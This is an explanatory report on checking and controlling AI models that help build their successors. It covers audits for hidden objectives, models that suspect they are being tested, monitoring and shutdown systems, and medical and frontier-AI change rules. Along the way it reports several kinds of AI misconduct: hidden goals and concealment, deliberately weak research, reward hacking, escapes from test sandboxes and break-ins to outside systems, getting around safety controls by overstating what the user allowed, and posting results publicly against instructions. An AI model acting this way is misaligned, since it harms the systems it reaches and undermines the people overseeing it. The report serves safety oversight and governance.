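Anthropic's August risk report raised the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report also covers a model that only Anthropic's staff will use. This model is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company as saying that the jump is smaller than the one to Mythos Preview. The smaller jump makes continuity a better argument here. But part of the evidence for continuity comes from problems that outside users would have reported, and a model without outside users adds no such evidence.

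### What audits can find

Researchers can test an audit by planting a fault in a model and asking people who don't know what the fault is to find it. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that score answers during training, by exploiting their supposed biases. For example, the model put chocolate in recipes where it did not belong because it had learned that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to conceal this objective.

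Four teams then investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data found the hidden objective, using several methods that included searching the training data and applying interpretability tools. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, as a customer could, and did not find it. An outside auditor therefore needs much more than a customer's access. Even full access may reveal less about an AI-built successor if a hidden trait came from training data that shows readers no sign of it.

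Anthropic describes several later tests of its own audits:

| Models with a planted fault | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 with ten different odd behaviours, each set by a prompt | An automated auditor found seven without human help |
| Four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 that flawed training had made misaligned | The automated audit rated all four as worse than the comparison models |
| Three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained to undermine Anthropic, mixed with two harmless ones | A person working with an automated auditor identified all three and did not accuse the harmless ones |
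| A model that puts faults into code only under conditions that build up over several sessions | The audit missed it |

The third test, from 2026, was easier than it sounds, because nobody had trained the three models to hide their intentions. In the first test, one behaviour the automated auditor missed was holding back on research, which an auditor can easily mistake for a lack of ability. This closely resembles the first danger in the previous table, a model that does safety research slightly badly.

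The most recent test in the risk update is the most useful for planning a handover. The audit missed the model's misbehaviour because it never created the conditions under which it occurred. Anthropic's monitoring of agents in use detects the misbehaviour, and its training monitors flag the data that produced it. A company is therefore safer with several different checks than with one thorough audit. Anthropic notes that its agents did not work under those conditions at the time, but that a new tool could change this. A change of tools or memory therefore calls for a new audit.

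### Models that suspect a test

An audit also becomes less informative if the model recognises it. Researchers measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model writes that it may be in a test, or by looking for the same idea in its internal activations. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's activations and found the idea there in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests.

Later models mentioned testing more often. Anthropic found more written mentions of it from Mythos 5 than from most recent Claude models, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reported a significant rise over that model's predecessors, with modest effects on behaviour. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, also wrote unusually often that it might be under test, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).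 The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported the highest figure, finding that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

The awareness figures of 29% in April and 96% in December come from different tests, so they do not show that awareness rose by that amount. Anthropic also found that its methods of measuring awareness gave different results. In addition, a model may consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is.

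Still, a figure as high as 96% makes a clean result hard to interpret. Suppose a model never misbehaves in 1,000 tests. In the worst case, it always behaves well when it suspects a test, so only the tests that it takes for real use count as evidence. If it suspects 29% of the 1,000 tests, 710 count, and the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour is about 0.4%. If it suspects 96%, only 40 count and the bound is 7.5%. The company would then need almost 18,000 tests to get the bound back to 0.4%.

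If a model suspects it is being tested but would behave the same otherwise, the suspicion does not distort the results. Anthropic checks this by suppressing the internal signals of suspicion and repeating the tests. With Mythos Preview, this modestly increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. With Mythos 5, it did not change behaviour dramatically. These results are reassuring, but Anthropic has no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose hidden misbehaviour. It also had not used the method in its most realistic tests of Mythos Preview.

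For that reason, Anthropic relies mainly on monitoring real work, where the model has no test to recognise. This evidence is better, but ordinary work rarely includes extreme situations. Relying on monitoring also means the company learns about a fault only after the model has started work.

A model can also mistake real use for a test. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, Claude models gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises after being told that everything was simulated. Anthropic's preliminary view is that the models may have explained away evidence that they were on the real internet. A model that suspects a test nearly all the time might make this mistake more often, so a company should measure how often a successor mistakes real use for a test, and how often it mistakes a test for real use.

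### What changed after February

Anthropic has not said publicly whether it repeated the 24-hour review. Its June system card for Mythos 5 has no section on such a review, and its August account of safety improvements does not mention one. Anthropic may have repeated the review without reporting it. The changes it has described concern training and monitoring more than review before internal use.

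In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. It had been producing new environments faster than its systems could check them. Any company that uses AI to build environments is likely to have the same problem. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments then in use and restored them only after repairs. It later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors, so faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

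To see what such faults can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems to finish its tasks. Models available to customers did not misbehave to the same degree. A company whose deployed model builds training environments for its successor should therefore check those environments as carefully as the finished model.

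By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its monitoring to most internal use of agents that run its frontier models. It had also added a program to its evaluations that blocks a model's attempt to break out of its test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. In September, Anthropic reported that its monitoring of internal use had caught rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed.

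Anthropic also let the incumbent model, Mythos Preview, read many of the company's internal discussions and asked it whether the draft alignment assessment of its successor, Mythos 5, was fair. Mythos Preview judged that it was, and noted that the draft omitted the reasons for some decisions that had made the new model worse in certain respects. It also wrote as though it were the model being assessed. Anthropic found the review broadly reasonable but slightly warmer in tone than its listed concerns seemed to merit. A reviewer with this much access is useful for finding omissions, but people should check the concerns themselves and give little weight to its overall verdict.

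## OpenAI's paused internal release in 2026 and the stage reviews that followed

Anthropic used its 24-hour review to look for a new model's faults before staff could use it. In the same year, OpenAI put a new model into limited internal use, monitored it, and suspended access when it misbehaved. Later in 2026, the company twice paused training of its most capable models, then published rules for moving a model from research to staff use and then to public release.

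### Access suspended and restored

The model was built to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, the model sometimes kept pursuing a goal by unauthorised means when its instructions or environment should have stopped it. OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed this behaviour. Shorter tests had been enough for earlier models because they tended to give up at obstacles.

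OpenAI suspended access and turned the failures into new tests designed to elicit the same behaviour. It also trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, since its models tended to forget them in long sessions. A new monitor checks the whole session rather than each action separately, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to something nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user. OpenAI restored limited access after testing the new safeguards on past situations. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

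Because few people used the model, OpenAI could suspend it before much work depended on it, and staff presumably still had the older models. If it had already fully replaced those models, suspending it would have required a rollback.

One weakness is that the user decides whether a paused session may continue, and the user wants the task finished and may have seen several false alarms that week. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of the safeguards cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often. After a serious alert, a second person should approve continuing the session, and the company should rerun the incident tests each time it makes the monitor less sensitive.

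### What the replay can show

For the replay, OpenAI recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model in them again with the new safeguards. OpenAI reported, without giving numbers, that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions than before, and it judged all the actions they missed to be of low severity.

A small set of replayed situations supports only a rough estimate of how often the monitor misses something serious. If OpenAI replayed 20 situations and the monitor missed nothing serious, it could still miss something serious in up to 15% of similar situations, by the same 3/n rule as for a canary release.

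The reconstruction was also imperfect. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the model may not repeat the same action, both because its behaviour varies and because the recreated environment differs from the original. If it misbehaves in only 12 of the 20 replays, the other eight do not test whether the monitor would have caught the misbehaviour. Running each situation ten times would help. OpenAI could also run the monitor on the original recordings, which need no reconstruction. A recording cannot show how the model would have reacted to an interruption, though, so it is worth using both replays and recordings.

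OpenAI changed the model's training and the monitoring at about the same time, which makes it harder to tell which change helped. OpenAI could find out by replaying the situations with the old model and the new monitor, then with the new model and the old monitor. If most of the improvement came from the monitor, the model would still be unsafe wherever the monitor does not run.

The most serious weakness is that the incidents used in the replay had also shaped the fix. A monitor can learn to recognise those 20 situations and still miss new ones. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, made a similar point about a different OpenAI model in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. He said that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may leave the cause in place, so a company needs evidence that the improvement holds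 beyond those tests. OpenAI could have used 12 of the 20 incidents to design the fix and kept eight for the final test. Better still, people who had not seen the fix could have written new test situations.

The severity ratings also need review. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on its machine, but the command timed out and nothing happened. It makes more sense to rate such an action by the damage it could have done, since a similar command may succeed next time.

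OpenAI reports that better results on the incident tests led to safer behaviour in real use. That is more convincing than the replay, though again it published no figures. Together, the evidence probably justified OpenAI's decision to restore limited access under close monitoring, but it would not have justified giving the model to everyone.

A company can run the new tests on every successor, just as programmers keep a test for each bug they have fixed. But if it also trains successors on the incidents behind the tests, a pass shows little more than that the training worked, so it should permanently keep some of the incidents out of the training data.

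### The pauses of August and September

The safeguards described in July were for staff who used the long-running model. The next serious failure came in early July, when OpenAI models in a cybersecurity evaluation got out of an isolated test environment and broke into parts of the company's research systems and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) says that a research model OpenAI did not plan to release was mainly responsible. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that nobody was monitoring this model because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do.

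OpenAI had learned to monitor long sessions in one part of the company while a capable model ran unmonitored in another. A company that finds a fault in a model its staff are using should immediately check where else it is running the same kind of model, including in tests and training.

OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then cleared them to resume one by one. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a larger slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity skill. OpenAI's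 safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards during the development of a model at that level, even if the company never releases it. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first OpenAI model to do so.

The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. A research model in training had gained limited access to the internet and sent a question to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their use of tools, while it looked for the cause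 and added blocks at two independent layers.

OpenAI decided not to resume training the model and planned a fresh run with more work on alignment. A fresh run costs more than returning to an earlier checkpoint, which Anthropic had done in February when its model began writing notes to an imaginary reviewer. Returning to a checkpoint is enough if the company knows when the fault entered, but otherwise any checkpoint it keeps could contain the fault.

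Later that month OpenAI also held back a new model because it fell short on staying within what users had authorised and on accurately reporting what it had done. This was an improvement on 2025, when OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o despite testers' doubts. The physicist Andrea Baronchelli, who studies how AI agents interact, told the Science Media Centre that it was peculiar even to debate such a decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

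### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that the practice of making safety cases comes from safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

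For a handover, this adds a gate much earlier than the usual ones, before the successor exists in its final form. The September incident is a good example of what such a document could do. The argument for that training run might have consisted of three claims:

1. The model cannot reach the internet.
2. If it does, the monitors will notice within minutes.
3. Once they notice, the run will stop automatically.

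The second claim held and the other two failed. If the third had been written down beforehand, someone would have asked for evidence that the shutdown worked. The obvious way to get it is a drill, in which engineers set off a false alarm and see whether the run stops. A list of safeguards is less likely to prompt that question, because it would have included the shutdown whether or not the shutdown worked.

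Unlike a bridge, a model in training changes while its safety case is in force, so evidence from week one may not apply in week six. The safety case therefore needs to state what would invalidate it, such as a jump in hacking skill or a new tool, and who must then stop the run.

OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually attack the barriers around its training environments. This is a sensible use of existing models, which can test far more than humans can. But a successor may be better at breaking the barriers than any model that has tried, so the existing models' failure to get out doesn't show that the barriers will contain the successor.

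### Reviews between research, staff use and public release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages. According to 日本時事新聞, the model has to pass a safety review, which also covers the safeguards, before each move to the next stage.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections | Evidence before the model enters |
|---|---|---|---|
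| Research | Isolated systems without internet access | Isolation and monitoring | Safety documentation, which OpenAI is still developing |
| Staff use | The internet, staff messages, source code and internal systems | Alignment, filters and monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easy the model is to monitor, including replays of past coding work |
| Public release | Customers' tasks and systems | Alignment, filters and later investigation of misuse | More safety tests, automated attacks, a second look at alerts from staff use, and outside testing of the most capable models |

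OpenAI describes the step from research to staff use as a major change in risk, because the model's actions can then directly affect the systems the company uses to build its software. For an AI-built successor, this step deserves at least as much attention as public release, since it is usually when the new model starts to work on the next one. Many companies, however, would require a formal decision only for public release.

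The stages are also better connected than separate tests would be, because alerts from staff use inform the decision on public release. A rare failure in a long session can still block the release of a model that passed every short test. To catch such failures, the internal stage, like a canary release, has to last longer than those sessions, and staff have to give the model the kinds of work that customers will.

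Exposure does not always grow from one stage to the next, although the sequence is built on that assumption. OpenAI points out that researchers sometimes run a model on a larger scale than the public can, for example with 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A model in the first stage may also lack the safety training that a released model gets. Baronchelli warns that tests of single agents cannot always predict how a group will behave, and that group size can change the outcome. A move from ten agents to 10,000 should therefore need its own review, even if the model never leaves the research environment.

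The stage reviews decide which group of users gets the model next, but they don't cover the code, training data and test results it produces, which can reach other groups before the model does. Suppose a model fails its review for staff use after a month of research in isolation. OpenAI can keep the model isolated, but another training run may already include a dataset that the model cleaned. The company would need a similar review for material leaving the research stage, and a lineage record to trace anything that left before the model was reviewed.

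### What a halt within 35 seconds can and cannot do

OpenAI's *Control Room*, from 9 November, introduces a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a monitor, which may act automatically if the risk is high enough, sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it does not. The delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent permissions, and OpenAI is working to remove it.

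This design fixes the September fault for every job, because the check sits in software that all jobs have to use and doesn't depend on each researcher remembering to build a stop into their own program. If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, frontier research jobs lose permission until it returns. That is the safer default, although a fault in one program can then stop much of the company's research. Cloudflare chose the opposite default for many of its services, which keep running on their last good file, but a website filter that runs for an hour too long does less harm than an unsupervised model would.

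The 35 seconds begin only when a person or program decides to stop the job. The run in the September incident lasted nearly three hours, but it would have ended after about 19 minutes if someone had decided to stop it when the person acknowledged the alert. Most of those 19 minutes would have been spent noticing the problem. In August OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, its teams then had to pause the job unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If both steps took the full 30 minutes, the final 35 seconds would be about 1% of the total time. OpenAI would now gain more from faster detection and clear authority to stop a job than from removing the cache.

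For large groups of agents, though, even the last few seconds matter. If 10,000 agents each act once every five seconds, they take 70,000 actions in 35 seconds.

A halt, like a rollback, does not reverse what the model has already done, and a program that an agent started earlier may keep running without the model. In a case from the July report, the long-running model posted an improved method for training small language models on a public website, although its instructions were to share results only inside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already read it, and six later records in a public speed contest cite it. Claude Opus 4.7, a competitor's model, used the method in its own entry. This method was useful and apparently harmless, but a subtly faulty one could have spread into other companies' work just as quickly.

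After a halt, engineers need a list of everything the job produced and every program it started. The same central system could keep that list, since it already tracks each job.

### Pausing a model that does the research

OpenAI's pauses show that a company can stop its most advanced training for a week or two, but not whether it could do the same with a model that its researchers use all day. Much of what stopped in August was the training of future models. OpenAI said the stricter controls had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that many Astra training and evaluation jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. Monitoring also requires ongoing computing power, roughly 20% of the amount needed to run the monitored models.

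The dependence is likely to grow, since OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. Its monitors already rely on automated investigators that read a suspicious session in increasing detail. If the same model writes code, runs those investigations and repairs the company's isolation software, a full halt would remove both the monitors and the engineers' main tool. Leaving some copies running would mean trusting a model that the engineers had just found reason to distrust.

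The company can avoid that choice by keeping an older or unrelated model on standby, provided that this model also runs the monitors. It can test whether this is realistic by scheduling a day without the newest model, before an emergency forces one. If essential work stops, the company depends too much on the successor to count a pause as a safeguard.

It helps to decide before a pause which work will resume first. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work, which makes sense when the fault is in the barriers around the model. If the fault might be in the model's own research, safety work should restart using a different model, because the paused model could introduce subtle errors into the tests used to decide whether to end the pause.

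Competition adds to the pressure to resume. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had discussed a voluntary pause that rival companies would join at a staff meeting in September, and that agreement might be hard to reach. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) covered his speech later that month, in which he called for global standards. Without them, each company deciding how long to pause has to consider what its competitors might do in that time.

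### Who checks the reviewers

The people who decide whether a model advances mostly work for OpenAI. Under the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The November arrangements keep the internal group and the board committee. The board can question management but relies heavily on information from management.

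Barez welcomed OpenAI's willingness to hold back a model but said that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis, who studies AI in health at the University of Sheffield, went further and asked for enforceable, government-led rules. He thinks talk of slowing down has changed little. OpenAI has agreed in principle. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October, asks governments to strengthen public bodies that can test models before deployment and to support independent assessments.

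On 16 November OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside organisations, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the terms. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed, and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. A team of six from Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will spend four months on four claims: that training did not reward working against the company, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims are the right ones to examine, because OpenAI would have to defend them if it built a safety case for internal use.

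The terms limit what outsiders will learn. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish the fact another way. Apollo may, however, say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how redactions weakened the report, so readers can at least see where evidence is missing.

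Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing credible partners, but concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Safety researchers made the same criticism in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says it gives assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including model checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Altman said that outside opinions on safety work would become increasingly valuable.

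The dispute over access is partly about what happens if an assessor finds something bad. The published terms cover investigating and reporting, and none of the terms Mowshowitz quotes lets an assessor stop a model from moving to the next stage. A report that arrives four months later may describe a model that OpenAI has already replaced. For a handover, a shorter opinion before staff start using the model would be more useful than a thorough one afterwards, provided OpenAI had to answer it in writing before going ahead.

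## Medical device rules and frontier AI laws on changing an approved model

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can keep a model from release, unlike OpenAI's outside assessors. The maker of an AI-enabled medical device, such as software that reads X-rays, needs FDA authorisation before selling it. The maker generally needs authorisation again for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, and retraining the model often counts as such a change.

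The maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device, describing future changes and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without filing a new application each time it retrains the model. According to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, such plans appeared as early as 2020. Congress wrote them into law in December 2022.

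### The three parts of a plan

The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). It has the same three parts as the December 2024 version, which explains each part at length. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that doesn't follow it has to persuade the agency some other way.

The first part, the description of modifications, lists the planned changes. The FDA wants only a few, each specific enough to test. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same type to improve accuracy, supporting another make of camera, and tuning for a subgroup of the patients the device already serves. The device's intended use has to stay the same. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether updates install automatically, and whether every hospital gets the same update.

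The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. Developers must not have access to the test data, which should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. The maker sets pass marks beforehand and compares each new version with both the original device and the current version. If a new version fails and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker records the result and does not release the change. The maker may test again if an investigation shows that the cause was outside the plan. This prevents the maker from repeating a test until a bad version passes by luck, which is a danger with canary releases.

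The protocol also covers how users will learn about an update and how the maker will monitor it. Rollback gets little attention. An appendix includes one question about whether the maker will have criteria or a plan for returning devices to a previous version, "if applicable". Knight Capital's experience suggests asking for more, such as proof that the old version still works with the hospital's current equipment.

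The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change and describes how the changes interact and their combined effect. An assessment of the combined changes might have helped OpenAI before its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

A maker that departs from its plan risks legal action, including seizure of the device. To change the plan itself, it generally has to apply to the FDA again.

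### A bedside alarm that learns to predict

One example in the guidance is intensive-care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The retrained model must have a significantly lower false-alarm rate, and its sensitivity (the share of real episodes it detects) must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's.

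The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original detects 92% of episodes and the margin is 2 percentage points. The maker must then show that the new version detects more than 90%. If it detects 920 of 1,000 episodes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 90.3% to 93.7%, and the version passes this part of the test. If it detects 368 of 400, also 92%, the interval starts at about 89.3%, and the version fails because the sample is too small to rule out a detection rate of 90% or less.

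In the FDA's first scenario, the retrained model meets both criteria. The maker updates the label, tells users and releases the new version without a new submission.

In the second scenario, sensitivity and false alarms stay the same after retraining, but the maker notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. To add this to the device's approved uses, the maker must file a new submission, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

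In this case, the maker has to file a new submission because it wants to claim the new ability. That rule is reasonable for a bedside alarm, since the software can do little except sound an alarm. But a coding agent that has become able to break into networks can use that ability whether or not the company advertises it. For a frontier model, discovering such an ability should be enough to require a new review.

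In another example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it for a group of patients named in the plan, but has to use a different reference standard (the accepted right answer for each test case). The FDA had authorised the retraining, but the maker needs a new submission because it changed how it measures success. An AI company could adopt the same rule. If the deployed model has rewritten the tests or replaced the grader, the successor's results should not count under the old approval until people have reviewed the new tests or grader.

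### Use so far, and what happens after release

The FDA had authorised 1,451 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, 295 of them in that year, according to a vendor's press release, PR Urgent's *New FDA Data Requirements for AI-Enabled SaMD* (2026). This total includes devices without a change control plan, so it is weak evidence of how widely makers use these plans. The FDA's examples are hypothetical and provide no evidence of how well the plans work.

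Outsiders would find it hard to judge updates made under an approved change plan. The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the tests and the pass marks, leaving out trade secrets, but the results for each later update stay in the maker's own records. The agency does not intend to re-review changes that followed the plan. It expects makers to monitor safety and performance after an update, but they can argue that monitoring beyond the general requirements is unnecessary. A weak plan could therefore let through several weak updates before anyone outside the company looked at them.

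Other countries may follow the American approach. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised a document on how agencies can adopt such plans.

Devices built on a large language model are harder to fit into a plan, because another company may change the model. In August, FDA (2026) asked for public comments on a discussion paper about generative AI in medical devices. The paper sets no policy. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps device makers with FDA submissions, describes the paper's main ideas in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The maker would test the finished device on a range of skills, including deciding when to send a patient to emergency care, and might then try it in shadow running. After a change, the maker would test the same skills again. An AI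 system could grade the answers if it were independent of both the device maker and the model's developer.

The FDA also asks how device makers should detect and respond to updates by the model's developer. Innolitics advises them to negotiate a fixed model version and advance notice of changes. A fixed version helps only until the developer retires it. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice of retirement, so a device maker might have two months to test a replacement and, if its plan did not cover the switch, to obtain a new authorisation.

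The most disputed question may be whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy, favours this because a pre-release study tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The change would also save its clients money. Monitoring finds such failures only after patients have encountered them, so accepting more uncertainty makes more sense for a tool that drafts letters than for one that sets insulin doses. The paper drew more than 500 comments offering conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

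### The European code and California's SB 53

The two best-developed sets of rules for frontier models require companies to assess and report risks, but not to get permission for each new model.

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe. A company can show that it meets them by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety chapter is by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta declined. As CSET explains, signatories carry out a full risk assessment before releasing a new model or significantly updating an existing one.

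The company sends the EU's AI Office a model report with the results and its argument that the risks are acceptable. The company has to update the report if something seriously weakens that argument, such as further training or new tools that have made the model much more capable. When the company makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

The code has fewer requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can skip independent outside evaluation if it shows that its model is similarly safe to one that already complies with the code. The criteria include comparable benchmark performance. The company also doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's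 *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

This exemption suits a smaller or cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested. It is riskier for an AI-built successor, because similar benchmark scores may not reveal inherited traits or evaluation awareness. A company that claims the exemption should also have to compare how the two models behave in long, realistic tasks.

California's SB 53, by contrast, lets the developer decide which changes to a model are substantial, much as CrowdStrike decided which of its updates were only data. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heavier duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. A large developer must also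 summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and say how far outside evaluators took part. It must also publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

SB 53 is more explicit than the EU rules about internal use. A large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks from using its models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. Most EU duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, although the code also asks signatories to assess risks during development.

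Neither rule requires outside approval before a successor starts work on the next model. Anthropic gave its staff access to Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before publishing the model's system card, so a quarterly summary could easily arrive after the most important weeks of internal use. OpenAI's stage reviews happen earlier, but the company conducts them itself.

| Rule | Legal position in December 2026 |
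|---|---|
| FDA change control plans | In US law since December 2022; current guidance dates from August 2025 |
| FDA paper on generative AI | No legal force; comments closed on 19 October 2026 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Apply from 2 August 2025, with enforcement powers from 2 August 2026; models already on the market have until August 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Took effect on 1 January 2026 |

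### Bounded and unbounded change

The medical plan works because the FDA can judge a change before it exists. The bedside alarm has one job, the retraining has a stated purpose, and doctors can establish afterwards whether a patient really became unstable. A frontier company often trains a successor to do things the incumbent could not, and learns what those are only by testing it. Several parts of the plan would still be useful:

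| Part of the medical plan | Use for an AI-built successor |
|---|---|
| Pass marks set before training | Suitable for known faults and for tasks with a clear right answer |
| Test data kept from developers | Suitable if the incumbent has no access either |
| Comparison with the original and the latest version | Suitable while the company can still run the old model |
| New review before changing the plan | Suitable, and prevents the incumbent from weakening the gate |
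| List of planned changes | Suitable for small updates, but not for a new generation |
| Unchanged intended use | Unsuitable for a general agent, whose users keep finding new uses |

A release test that compares a new model only with the latest version can miss a slow decline over many versions. Comparing the new model with the original addresses this. For language models, the original soon becomes too weak to be a useful standard for skills, but it can remain a useful standard for faults. For example, if the first model in a series deleted files without permission in two of 10,000 tasks, its successors should not do so more often.

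A company's plan could also set upper limits on test scores. For example, it might let a new version replace the incumbent in customer support if accuracy falls by no more than 1 point and the score on a hacking test stays within 3 points of the incumbent's. If the hacking score rose from 40% to 62%, the plan would no longer apply and the company would have to carry out a full review, even if customers would get better answers. A fall to 20% should also trigger a full review, because the model may be underperforming on purpose. The European exemption has a similar upper limit, since it requires benchmark scores that do not materially exceed the earlier model's.

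Upper limits protect only against abilities that somebody measures. In the FDA's example, the maker noticed the alarm's new ability even though the plan had no test for it. An AI company would need a similar rule that takes a model out of the plan if testing or staff use reveals an important unexpected ability.

Most major successors would exceed the limits by design, so the plan would govern the many smaller changes between generations, such as system prompt edits or retraining to correct a known fault. This would leave reviewers more time for the successor itself.

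### Whether it matters who built the model

None of these rules becomes stricter as AI does more of the building. The FDA asks whether updates install automatically and whether the maker has automated how it decides which answers are correct, but it applies the same tests whether a person or a model wrote the training code. The European code comes closest to addressing AI's role. It calls for companies to describe how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and to consider the model's ability to automate AI research, but it sets no threshold for AI's share of the work.

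California's SB 53 applies based on training computation and revenue, and AI research could make the computation threshold less effective. If a deployed model finds a way to train an equally capable successor with a fifth of the computation, a successor that would have needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations would need only 6 × 10²⁵ and fall below the threshold.

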